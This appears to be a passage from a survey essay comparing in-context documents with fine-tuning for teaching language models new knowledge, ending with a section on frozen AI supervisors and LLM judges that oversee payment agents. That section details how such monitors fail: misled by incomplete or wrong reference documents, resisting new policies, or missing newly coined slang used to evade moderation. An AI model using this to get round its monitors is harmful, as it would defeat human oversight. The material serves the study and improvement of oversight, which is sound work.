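The tasks can become so extreme that later additions make the guide worse for ordinary questions. Si and colleagues therefore keep the hardest failure and the easiest success from each round, and test every version of the guide on both groups. They choose the version with the highest value of

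(hard tasks solved + 1)/(hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1)/(easy tasks + 1)

With five tasks in each group, a guide that helps the model solve two hard tasks and two easy ones scores 3/6 × 3/6, or 0.25. A guide that helps it solve four hard tasks and no easy ones scores 5/6 × 1/6, or 0.14. GPT-4.1 solved 16.5 percent of the benchmark with guides selected this way, compared with 14.7 percent with the guides from the last round.

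The percentages of CL-bench tasks solved were:

| Model | No guide | Guide written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.4 |

Everything specific in a guide comes from documents the model already had, so the gains show that it could extract more from them than it normally does. Asking for a summary helped little. Most of the improvement came from repeated attempts to use the material, followed by corrections. GPT-4.1 also had help from its grader, which was a stronger model.

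To test whether the guides helped only by giving general advice, such as checking the required format, Si and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 guides written for unrelated contexts. With these, it solved 12.5 percent of the tasks, so about 1.4 points of the 5.4-point gain came from general advice and the other 4 from content specific to the documents.

A guide's advice can be specific to one context and still concern presentation. In Si and colleagues' example, the context had over 172,000 characters, and the governing rules made up less than half of it. Without a guide, GPT-5.1 met 5 of the 15 criteria, answered in the wrong persona and misreported a vote or score of 8 to 5. With the guide, it met all 15. The guide included a reminder to work through the rules before answering, but it also specified which persona, headings and signature to use. The test with swapped guides can't separate the effects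 of these two kinds of help, because both are specific to one context.

A guide's value also depends on which model wrote it. GPT-4.1 solved 16.1 percent of the tasks with guides written by GPT-5.1, about as many as with its own. GPT-5.1 gained 2.0 points from GPT-4.1's guides and 4.7 from its own, so the weaker model's guides apparently left out much that the stronger model could have used.

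## Supplying knowledge in context compared with training it in

A guide like those in Si and colleagues' experiments has to be in the context for every question. Fine-tuning avoids this by putting the knowledge into the weights. Researchers have compared the two methods since at least 2023, and supplying knowledge in context has usually worked better, although most of the evidence concerns small models and simple facts.

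A fair comparison uses the same model, documents and questions for both methods. With the heating controller, a researcher would train one copy of a model on the manual, put the manual into the context of a second copy, and ask both the same questions. A third copy with neither would provide the no-document baseline. The comparison is unfair if the trained copy learns from questions and answers instead of the manual, because it also gets practice for the test. It is also unfair if the second copy receives only the page with the answer, since finding the right page is part of the task.

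### Recent events and obscure facts

In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November of that year, after the training cutoffs of the three models they tested. GPT-4 wrote 910 questions about passages from the articles, with four options each. One copy of each model trained on the passages. Another copy trained on ten paraphrases of each passage as well. For retrieval, software added up to five passages to each question. The percentages of correct answers were:

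| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Training on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Training with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Training on the passages, then retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |

Training without paraphrases barely helped two of the models and pushed Llama 2 below the 25 percent accuracy expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues suggested that a model has to be trained on a new fact in many wordings before it can use it. Even so, Mistral gained 11 points from training with paraphrases and 39 from retrieval.

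Retrieval was easy here because each question came from a single passage that the software could find again. But retrieval also scored higher than training in 28 of 30 comparisons on exam questions covering more familiar material (anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory), though usually by a smaller margin.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, asked twelve models for facts about people and things, many of them obscure. A typical question was where a certain Lisa Miller was born. The models trained on questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia summaries, so they also got practice at answering. For retrieval, the researchers at first assumed perfect software that always supplied the right summary. On one set of 14,000 questions, three of the models scored as follows:

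| Model | Neither | Training | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 (1.6 billion weights) | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

Training added between 0 and 9 points to these scores, and retrieval added between 49 and 59. Retrieval's larger gain is unsurprising, since a model given the right summary only has to find the answer in it. The small gains from training show how little a model may retain from a few questions about each subject.

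### Questions that combine several facts

Looking up one fact is the easiest use of a document. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) tests questions that require a model to combine two or more facts. For example, a model might be asked which state contains the university whose president resigned in March.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 10,000 questions from Wikipedia text about events in 2024. The researchers compared retrieval with fine-tuning on the text itself (unsupervised) and on questions with their answers (supervised). The models were small and came from 2023, so none of them could have seen the events in training. The percentages of correct answers were:

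| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Unsupervised fine-tuning | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, which seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the two methods were not compared on equal terms. DeepSeek wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, and both covered every passage, so many of the tested facts had probably already appeared in training as questions and answers. The fine-tuned models also had a new output layer that learned to choose among the four options, while the others had to give their choice as the next token.

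The results on QASC, an older set of science questions with eight answer options, suggest that much of the advantage comes from practice at answering questions. Training on QASC questions raised Mistral's physics score from 35.4 to 80.6 percent, while training on 17 million science sentences raised it only to 36.2 percent. The questions can hardly have contained more science than the sentences, so the model must have learned mainly how to answer this kind of question.

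The low scores for unsupervised fine-tuning may also be partly due to the set-up. Yang and colleagues divided the Wikipedia text into pieces of 1,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 200, but their general training settings cut off every sequence after 300 tokens. If that limit applied to these pieces, the models trained on little more than a third of the text.

### The reversal curse

A model that learns a fact through training may be able to use it in only one direction. For example, a model trained on the invented sentence "Ilse Varnholt is the designer of the Corrin Bridge" can name the bridge that Varnholt designed, but may fail to name the designer when asked about the bridge. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse.

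Training a model on a sentence that mentions "Ilse Varnholt" before "the Corrin Bridge" makes the bridge more probable after the name, but does little to make the name more probable after the bridge. The order matters much less if the sentence is in the context, because the model can attend from "Corrin Bridge" in a question to the same words in the sentence and copy the name from there.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated Berglund and colleagues' test with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They used 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the model was tested by giving it the description and having it pick the name from a list of four. It was almost always right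 when all the sentences were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them.

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the reversed facts, while guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so the score reflects a strong habit as well as missing knowledge. The training data also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the model always preferred those names, no matter which description it saw.

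### Reasoning about invented categories

Lampinen and colleagues also built datasets from invented words, so that the model could not rely on stored knowledge. One contains a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another contains 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The model did better on both datasets when it was given the information in context than when it was fine-tuned on it, and the difference was larger on the second.

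The richest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The researchers took the structure from the real world and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, the articles state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. To answer a test question, the model must then infer that gruds are rony. The wrong options are properties of other categories in the data, so the model can't eliminate them as unfamiliar.

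Supplying the articles in context worked better overall than training on them, especially for reversals and for conclusions drawn from two statements. It was slightly better even for rephrased statements from the articles. But on their largest datasets, the researchers put only one in eight documents into the context, partly because the model did worse as the context grew.

The advantage of context had limits. Context hardly helped with categories for which the data stated only the larger category they belonged to, leaving the model to infer everything else. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals in this dataset, perhaps because related statements supported them. For example, training on "birds include eagles" and training on "eagles have wings" can both strengthen a model's association between eagles and birds. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with context than with fine-tuning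 on some tests, including those that required drawing a conclusion from two statements, so the benefit of context depends on the model's ability to use it.

Nonsense words may also put context at a disadvantage. When the researchers replaced the fictional celebrities' names with invented words, the model's score with context fell significantly. Real documents normally contain more familiar language, so these tests may understate how well supplying knowledge in context works.

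### Adding inferences to the training data

If a model can draw conclusions in context that it misses after training, it can write them down first and then be trained on them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model produce such conclusions in two ways. They gave it a single sentence and had it write what followed, so that "trillips are taller than zax" should lead it to write that zax are shorter than trillips. They also gave it the whole dataset along with one document and had it look for conclusions that connected that document with the rest.

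Fine-tuning on the original data plus these conclusions did much better than fine-tuning on the original data alone. It did about as well as supplying the data in context on the celebrity test, and better on many of the tests with invented categories. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking". The conclusions add no information to the data, but they make the information already there easier to use.

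The prompt for single sentences included examples of reversals, so the added text probably contained many of the answers to the reversal questions. The improvement therefore does not mean that fine-tuning itself had become more flexible. Adding answers to the training text is no drawback for someone who wants a model to know a manual, but someone has to anticipate which conclusions users will need. A model with the manual in its context can draw those conclusions when a question comes up.

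### Side effects of training

Training on a fact can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,320 short texts, most of them odd or false. One was a claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water.

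Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They measured it by comparing the probability of the keyword after various unrelated openings, such as "The color of sand typically is":

priming score = average of P(keyword | opening) after training / P(keyword | opening) before training

If the probability of "vermilion" after one opening rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that opening contributes a ratio of 100. A word can therefore have a high score and still be unlikely, although in the example the model did start to write it.

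Priming was strongest for keywords to which the model gave a low probability before training. It usually occurred when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was little above that level. Three exposures to a text were enough to cause priming, even with other training material in between. The effect mostly stayed within a theme, so a text about a colour affected other answers about colours much more than answers about countries or jobs. When the text was in the prompt instead, the link between the keyword's probability and priming was much weaker.

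New knowledge is often surprising, so this is a serious problem when training it in. Sun and colleagues found two partial remedies. Rewriting a text so that it leads up to the surprising word in smaller steps reduced the priming score by a median of 75 percent in Google's PaLM 2 and 50 percent in two other models. Discarding the largest 8 percent of the weight changes reduced the score by a median of 96 percent in PaLM 2. With both methods, the model still learned the original text.

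*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined a different side effect. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris may correctly infer that he speaks French. If its training data includes other people in Paris who program in Java, it may also infer that he does too. The researchers created fictional people and paired each of five facts with a second fact. They trained models on both facts for a fifth of the people and on only the first fact for the rest, then tested them on predicting the missing fact.

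The score was the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 for first place. For cities and their real languages, the five models averaged between 0.00 and 0.13. For countries and programming languages, which have no real connection, they averaged between 0.15 (OLMo) and 3.63 (Qwen 2). A model that could only narrow the answer to the five programming languages would average 2, so most, but not all, of the models had learned the arbitrary connection.

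Huang and colleagues call these predictions hallucinations, but a careful person might also guess that Raul uses Java if everyone else in Paris whose work appears in the data uses it. The danger is that the model may later state this guess as a fact it learned, when no document contains it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using documents. Ovadia and colleagues report that Llama 2 scored 58.5 percent with retrieval before fine-tuning and 32.6 percent after it. Soudani and colleagues found an even larger drop when they trained all of StableLM2's weights. With the right summary in context, its score fell from 76.1 percent to 32.5 percent after training on one set of questions, and to 5.9 percent after training on another. When they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, the score rose to 82.1 percent. The training questions came without documents, so full training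 may have taught the model to answer without using them.

### Arguments for using the weights

A document in the context adds computation to every query. If customers ask 10,000 questions about a 50,000-token manual, the model has to attend to 500 million tokens of manual in total. The provider can store and reuse the keys and values that attention needs, but *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) points out that this store grows in proportion to the length of the text. It takes up memory and slows the system down.

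Some collections are also too large for any context, and models often use long contexts less well than short ones, as the results on CL-bench suggested. Retrieval reduces the length but sometimes finds the wrong passage. The best retrieval software in Soudani and colleagues' tests ranked the right summary first for only 59 percent of the 14,000 questions. With that software, Mistral's score fell from 80.3 to 60.1 percent. Supplying the top three passages raised it to 65.2 percent. That was about twice its score after training without retrieval, but an error rate of about a third would be unacceptable for many uses.

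The case for training is strongest for abilities that improve with practice. After training, a small translation model scored about as well at translating into Kalamang as Gemini did with the whole grammar book in context, and reinforcement learning taught other models to use documents better. In both cases the models learned a procedure rather than a list of facts, and they learned it from thousands of examples.

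### Facts, concepts and skills

Most of these comparisons test facts about familiar things. For example, a model can learn who resigned in March 2024 without needing a new concept of resignation. The studies by Ovadia, Soudani and Yang and their colleagues therefore support only the conclusion that, when the answer to a question is in a text, supplying the text works better than briefly training a small model on it.

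The invented categories come closer to new concepts. A model has to combine statements about several new words and infer things about gruds that no article states, which meets the condition of transfer. But the relations, such as "is a type of", are familiar, and the categories have the same structure as real ones, with "grud" standing in for "dog", even if a model can't easily detect the substitution.

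Lampinen and colleagues also tried a procedure that they designed to be unfamiliar. It turns a mathematical expression into its "derivatoid", using rules that resemble those of calculus but give different results. The derivatoid of 35ˣ is x³⁵, and that of sin x is "meep x". For a product, the model has to swap the two factors and add the product of their derivatoids:

35ˣ × sin x → sin x × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep x

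The model saw only worked examples, not the rules, and the test combined types of expression that had not appeared together in the examples. When there were few examples, supplying them in context worked better than fine-tuning. Adding examples steadily improved the fine-tuning results but made little difference to the in-context results. This fits the idea that a model can pick up a procedure quickly from context, while training benefits more from extended practice. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary, and they graded answers by overlap with the correct one, so a high-scoring derivatoid may still be wrong.

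In one variation, the training answers began with a line that identified the types of expression involved, such as an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. This improved fine-tuning with eight examples. Putting the same line after the answer did not produce the same improvement, so the model may have benefited from writing the line before it answered rather than from training on the information in it.

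Fine-tuning can also teach a model something that no single training example states. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Treutlein and colleagues found that models could work out an unnamed concept from scattered clues in their training data and then use it in quite different tasks. But Lampinen and colleagues note that a model can succeed at such tasks by connecting the new material to a process it already knows. The same difficulty arises with arbitrary labels such as "foo".

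A better comparison would use definitions such as the one for "brall". One copy of a model would train on the entry, with paraphrases and worked-out consequences, and another would have the entry in its context. Both would then have to decide whether Ben still owes Ana the money after she moves in with him in May and out again in August. The reversal curse suggests that a model trained only on "A brall is a loan that..." might be able to explain the word but fail to produce it when someone describes such a loan.

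### Storing a document for repeated use

Some researchers have tried to combine the two methods by letting a model read a document in context and then storing the effect. The usual technique is context distillation. A teacher, which has the document in its context, and a student, which does not, predict the next token of the same text. Training reduces the difference between their predictions, normally measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

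KL = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. Suppose a manual lists error code E47 as a blocked drain. The teacher gives "blocked" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens a combined 0.1, while the student gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It reaches zero when the student, without seeing the manual, makes the same predictions as the teacher.

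*Cartridges* trains a short set of keys and values, called a cartridge, that the model treats like text in its context. The model's weights stay frozen. To get enough training material, a model reads the document in pieces and writes questions and answers about each one, a process called self-study. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives a typical compression of 10 to 100 times, so a manual of 100,000 tokens would take up the space of 1,000 to 10,000. *Cartridges* reports that a model with a cartridge answers a broad range of questions about as well as one with the full text, and that users can combine several cartridges without training them together.

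The preparation takes a lot of work, so the saving comes only later. *Cartridges++* used between about 131,000 and 640,000 question-answer pairs for each collection of documents. That effort makes sense for a statute book that thousands of people consult, but not for a contract that one person reads once.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) avoids separate training for each document. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads a document once and produces an adapter of a type known as LoRA. For each weight matrix W that it changes, the model then uses

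W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Unlike the temporary edit to which Dherin and colleagues likened a document in the context, an adapter is lasting and has to serve for every question.

An adapter may not be the best place for the knowledge. *Cartridges* compared storing it as keys and values with storing it in a LoRA adapter, and got better results from keys and values, both on questions about the document and on other tasks. *Internalizer* (October 2026) lists further weaknesses of *Doc-to-LoRA*. *Doc-to-LoRA* was trained only on answering questions about documents, which may not prepare it for other uses. It also needs a new hypernetwork for every base model, and was tested only on models with two to seven billion weights. *Internalizer*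 is a competing method, so its developers had reason to stress these problems, but the problems are all relevant to whether such an adapter could hold a new concept.

A stored document can also interfere with answers to unrelated questions, much as training on odd facts does. *Cartridges++* calls this "off-context derailment". The researchers tried remedies including mixing general material into the training and using a classifier to decide whether a question concerns the document.

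In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) present a system that updates a model's memory from a document, guided by a plain-language instruction about what to store. A clinic could give it recorded calls and have it learn when nurses refer patients to a doctor, but ignore outdated advice about doses. They trained and tested it on short lists of deliberately false facts, such as that Angola is in Antarctica, and checked that the model still placed Kenya in Africa. They report good results with kinds of instruction not in the training data. The test covers facts, formatting and refusals to answer, but not new rules that a model would have to apply to unfamiliar cases.

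In context distillation, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. *Internalizer* criticizes *Doc-to-LoRA* on these grounds, since a weak teacher determines what the adapter stores. If the teacher reads the entry for "brall" and overlooks the exception for moving into the borrower's home, the student learns to overlook it too. Storing a document in the adapter can reduce the compute needed to answer a question, but the student can learn a concept this way only as well as the teacher understood it from the text.

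## What an AI supervisor can judge with a document in hand

Suppose a company uses a frozen model to supervise the AI agents that handle its payments, and has learned from a year of testing what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes. The company then bans agents from making bralls with its money, but the supervisor's training covered nothing like a brall. Fine-tuning the supervisor on the new rule could also change its other verdicts, much as training on one odd sentence about vermilion changed a model's answers about sand, so the company would have to repeat much of its testing. Putting the rule in the context does not change the weights, and the company can correct or withdraw the text at any time.

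This argument for keeping a trusted supervisor frozen and updating it with documents depends on five premises:

1. Someone has documented the new concept.
2. The document is accurate.
3. The supervisor receives the passage that bears on the case.
4. It can apply the passage to cases that the document does not state.
5. Applying the passage correctly is enough to judge well.

A verdict can go wrong if any of these five premises fails. If each held in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 percent (0.9⁵).

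The best evidence comes from LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Researchers mostly use them to score benchmarks, not to stop payments, but the job is similar because a judge reads a piece of text, often with reference material, and decides whether the text is acceptable.

### Concepts that nobody has written down

A short explanation of a new term can improve a judge's verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models to decide whether users' prompts were safe. One set of 194 prompts contained slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the models' training cutoffs, and the prompts were ambiguous to anyone who did not know them. The researchers scored the judges by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe prompts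 that the judge flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Adding an explanation of the new term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10 percent. Explanations from other prompts did no notable harm. With the correct explanations, some smaller models did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The average gain probably understates how much an explanation can help, because some judges got many prompts right without one, either from other clues in the sentence or because their training had covered the term.

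But annotators had to write each explanation, and people often coin slang to get past moderators. The supervisor is therefore most vulnerable before anyone has noticed a new term or trick. Documents at least shorten this period. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends classifiers that read a written policy when developers have too few examples to train an ordinary classifier. A company that has seen one brall can write a rule against bralls the same day, but it might take months to collect enough examples to train a classifier.

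### Errors and gaps in the document

Reference material is often wrong, even in well-known benchmarks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) starts with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of the 40 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

To measure the damage that such errors do, they compared judges' verdicts with those of human experts, using Cohen's κ:

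κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If a judge and the experts agree on 85 percent of answers and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.7. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, five judges reached 0.69 with an expert-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference edited to be wrong, so an inaccurate document can be worse than none.

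A document can also mislead by leaving something out. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which are published as numbered documents and often replaced by newer ones. The judge had to check answers about which document specified a given subject on a given date. It received the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In most conditions it also received a line from an official-looking record of replacements.

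With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 answers that cited a replaced document. A simple program that looked up the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that those 24 outdated documents appeared to be still in force. The numbers of wrong answers caught, out of 24, were:

| Judge | No record | Listed as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
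|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it still had both documents. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but hardly helped. The warning helped three of the judges, but apparently by making them disregard the record. With the warning, GPT-5.5 again wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, as it had without the record. It had flagged none of them with the unqualified record. The test covers one collection of documents and few cases, so the ranking of the judges means little, but all four also caught fewer cases with a second random set of deletions.

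Gaps in a document also make some verdicts more reliable than others. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that when 624 answers were judged against a list of reference answers, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 wrongly rejected, mostly because the list was incomplete. An answer that matched a reference was almost always right, but one that matched none could easily be right too. A company that gives its AI supervisor a list of permitted payments should likewise expect more wrongful rejections than wrongful approvals.

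A person can check the document before the supervisor uses it. Krumdick and colleagues found that reference answers written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked nearly as well as those written by experts (κ of 0.61 versus 0.69). Checking takes less work than writing, but a person checking the definition of a new concept must already understand the concept.

### Getting the right passage to the supervisor

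A judge without the relevant text usually can't compensate by being more capable. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

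Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large collection of claims with known labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The source mattered far more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

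Retrieval errors reduce this benefit. In one test, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of unfounded complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points, but supplying only the most relevant 11 percent of the source preserved 98 percent of the recall. That last result may not hold for rulebooks, because a rule about bralls, like a rule of Kalamang grammar, may share no words with the case it applies to.

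A supervisor that lacks the rules can also make other systems perform worse if they act on its reports. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84 to 70 percent. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share instead rose to 87 percent. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the numerical targets they had set in advance, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

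### An answer key and a rulebook

Krumdick and colleagues' main experiment shows what a judge needs when it does not already know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with worked answers, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200, three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers excluded the 14 percent on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges, with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. For questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, agreement with the human verdicts (κ) on single answers was:

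| Judge | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The judges' verdicts on these questions were little better than chance without a correct reference, but even the smallest judge did reasonably well with one. All five models are now old, and a stronger judge would fail on fewer questions, but no judge can answer every question.

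This is less encouraging for a supervisor with a document than it looks, because a reference answer settles the question the judge has to grade, and the judge mainly has to compare two texts. A supervisor given a definition of "brall" still has to work out for itself whether a particular payment falls under it.

CL-bench's grader, GPT-5.1, is an extreme case of the same advantage. It had solved under a quarter of the tasks itself, but Dou and colleagues found its grading more than 90 percent accurate in a human check of 100 graded answers.

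However, it graded with rubrics written by experts who already understood the concept. In the drone example, an expert had already made the airspace request a criterion, so the grader only had to check whether the answer included it. A supervisor given only the documentation must first work out what to look for, and the models tested on the benchmark often failed at this step. Having the supervisor write its own rubric may not solve the problem, since GPT-4o's own references did not help it on questions it could not answer.

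The 90 percent figure also needs a baseline. The ten models solved 17.2 percent of tasks on average, so if the 100 answers were correct at the same rate, a grader that failed every answer would have been right about 83 percent of the time.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A closer parallel to the supervisor is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI trained to classify text according to whatever written policy a developer supplies. In the main test, each input came with several policies at once, and a model got credit only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The scores, in percent, come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

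| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

OpenAI built the safeguard models from the two gpt-oss models, so comparing them shows the effect of training a model to work from policies. This training added 12 to 14 points on the test with several policies and 3 to 4 points on the other two tests. The smaller safeguard model slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking on the main test, so a supervisor need not be the largest model available.

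The scores of 46.3 percent and below are less alarming than they look. OpenAI does not state how many policies each input had. If there were five and errors were independent, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 86 percent accuracy on each policy. That accuracy is still too low for a supervisor whose verdicts take effect without review.

These results provide little evidence about whether the models learned new concepts from the policy. OpenAI did not run the models without the policy, and two of the three tests cover familiar kinds of harmful or toxic text, much of which a model could classify correctly from stored knowledge. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the policy-reading models. Training a classifier may therefore be worth the effort for a serious, long-standing risk. A written policy is suitable when the risk is too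 new for anyone to have collected those examples.

### When the document contradicts stored knowledge

If the company defines "loan" to mean a brall, or permits something that most companies forbid, the supervisor has to give up its usual verdict. In some of the experiments on new vocabulary, models resisted new definitions of familiar words, and judges show a similar resistance.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate by the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong one. For each reference there was one candidate that matched it and one that did not, so a judge that rejected everything would be right half the time. The largest drops occurred on science questions with the correct answer swapped for a random one of the same type. The percentages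 of correct verdicts were:

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

In most errors, the judge rejected a candidate answer that matched the swapped reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's stored knowledge, so the judges could do the task but relied on that knowledge when the reference contradicted it.

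Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem. Larger models within a family do still have it, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the risk may grow with newer models such as GPT-5.2, but its direct evidence on judging is limited to 50 examples checked by people and a look at where GPT-4o disagreed with the human checkers.

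Prompting helped GPT-4o only a little. On the same science questions, a more forceful instruction to follow the reference cut the drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Facts that change quickly caused smaller drops than stable ones, probably because the judges had weaker priors about them. A supervisor is therefore likely to accept a rule on a wholly new subject more readily than a change to an old rule.

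Some of this resistance is reasonable. A random swap could make someone who is not a footballer the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and a judge might fairly suspect a mistake. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges sometimes recognised that a reference was wrong, overruled it and graded the answer correctly. A judge willing to overrule a company's document can catch misprints, but it can also reject changes the company made deliberately. As with redefined words, stating in the document that a change is deliberate may help.

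Alloula and colleagues tested the judges with altered policies, which stated, for example, that sexual content was no longer unsafe or that neutral information on a sensitive subject was always unsafe. The judges mostly did not change their verdicts to match. The same judges had learned new slang from a one-line explanation, so they could use new information about a prompt much more easily than a new standard for judging it.

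### Recognising a violation and knowing whether it matters

A supervisor can apply a definition perfectly and still judge badly. Suppose one of the company's agents lends a contractor 5 euros for a train ticket, on terms that cancel the debt if the company moves office. The loan is a brall, so the supervisor flags it, although nobody would care. Another agent gives a supplier 50,000 euros outright. That payment is a gift, not a brall, so a supervisor that checks only for bralls lets it through.

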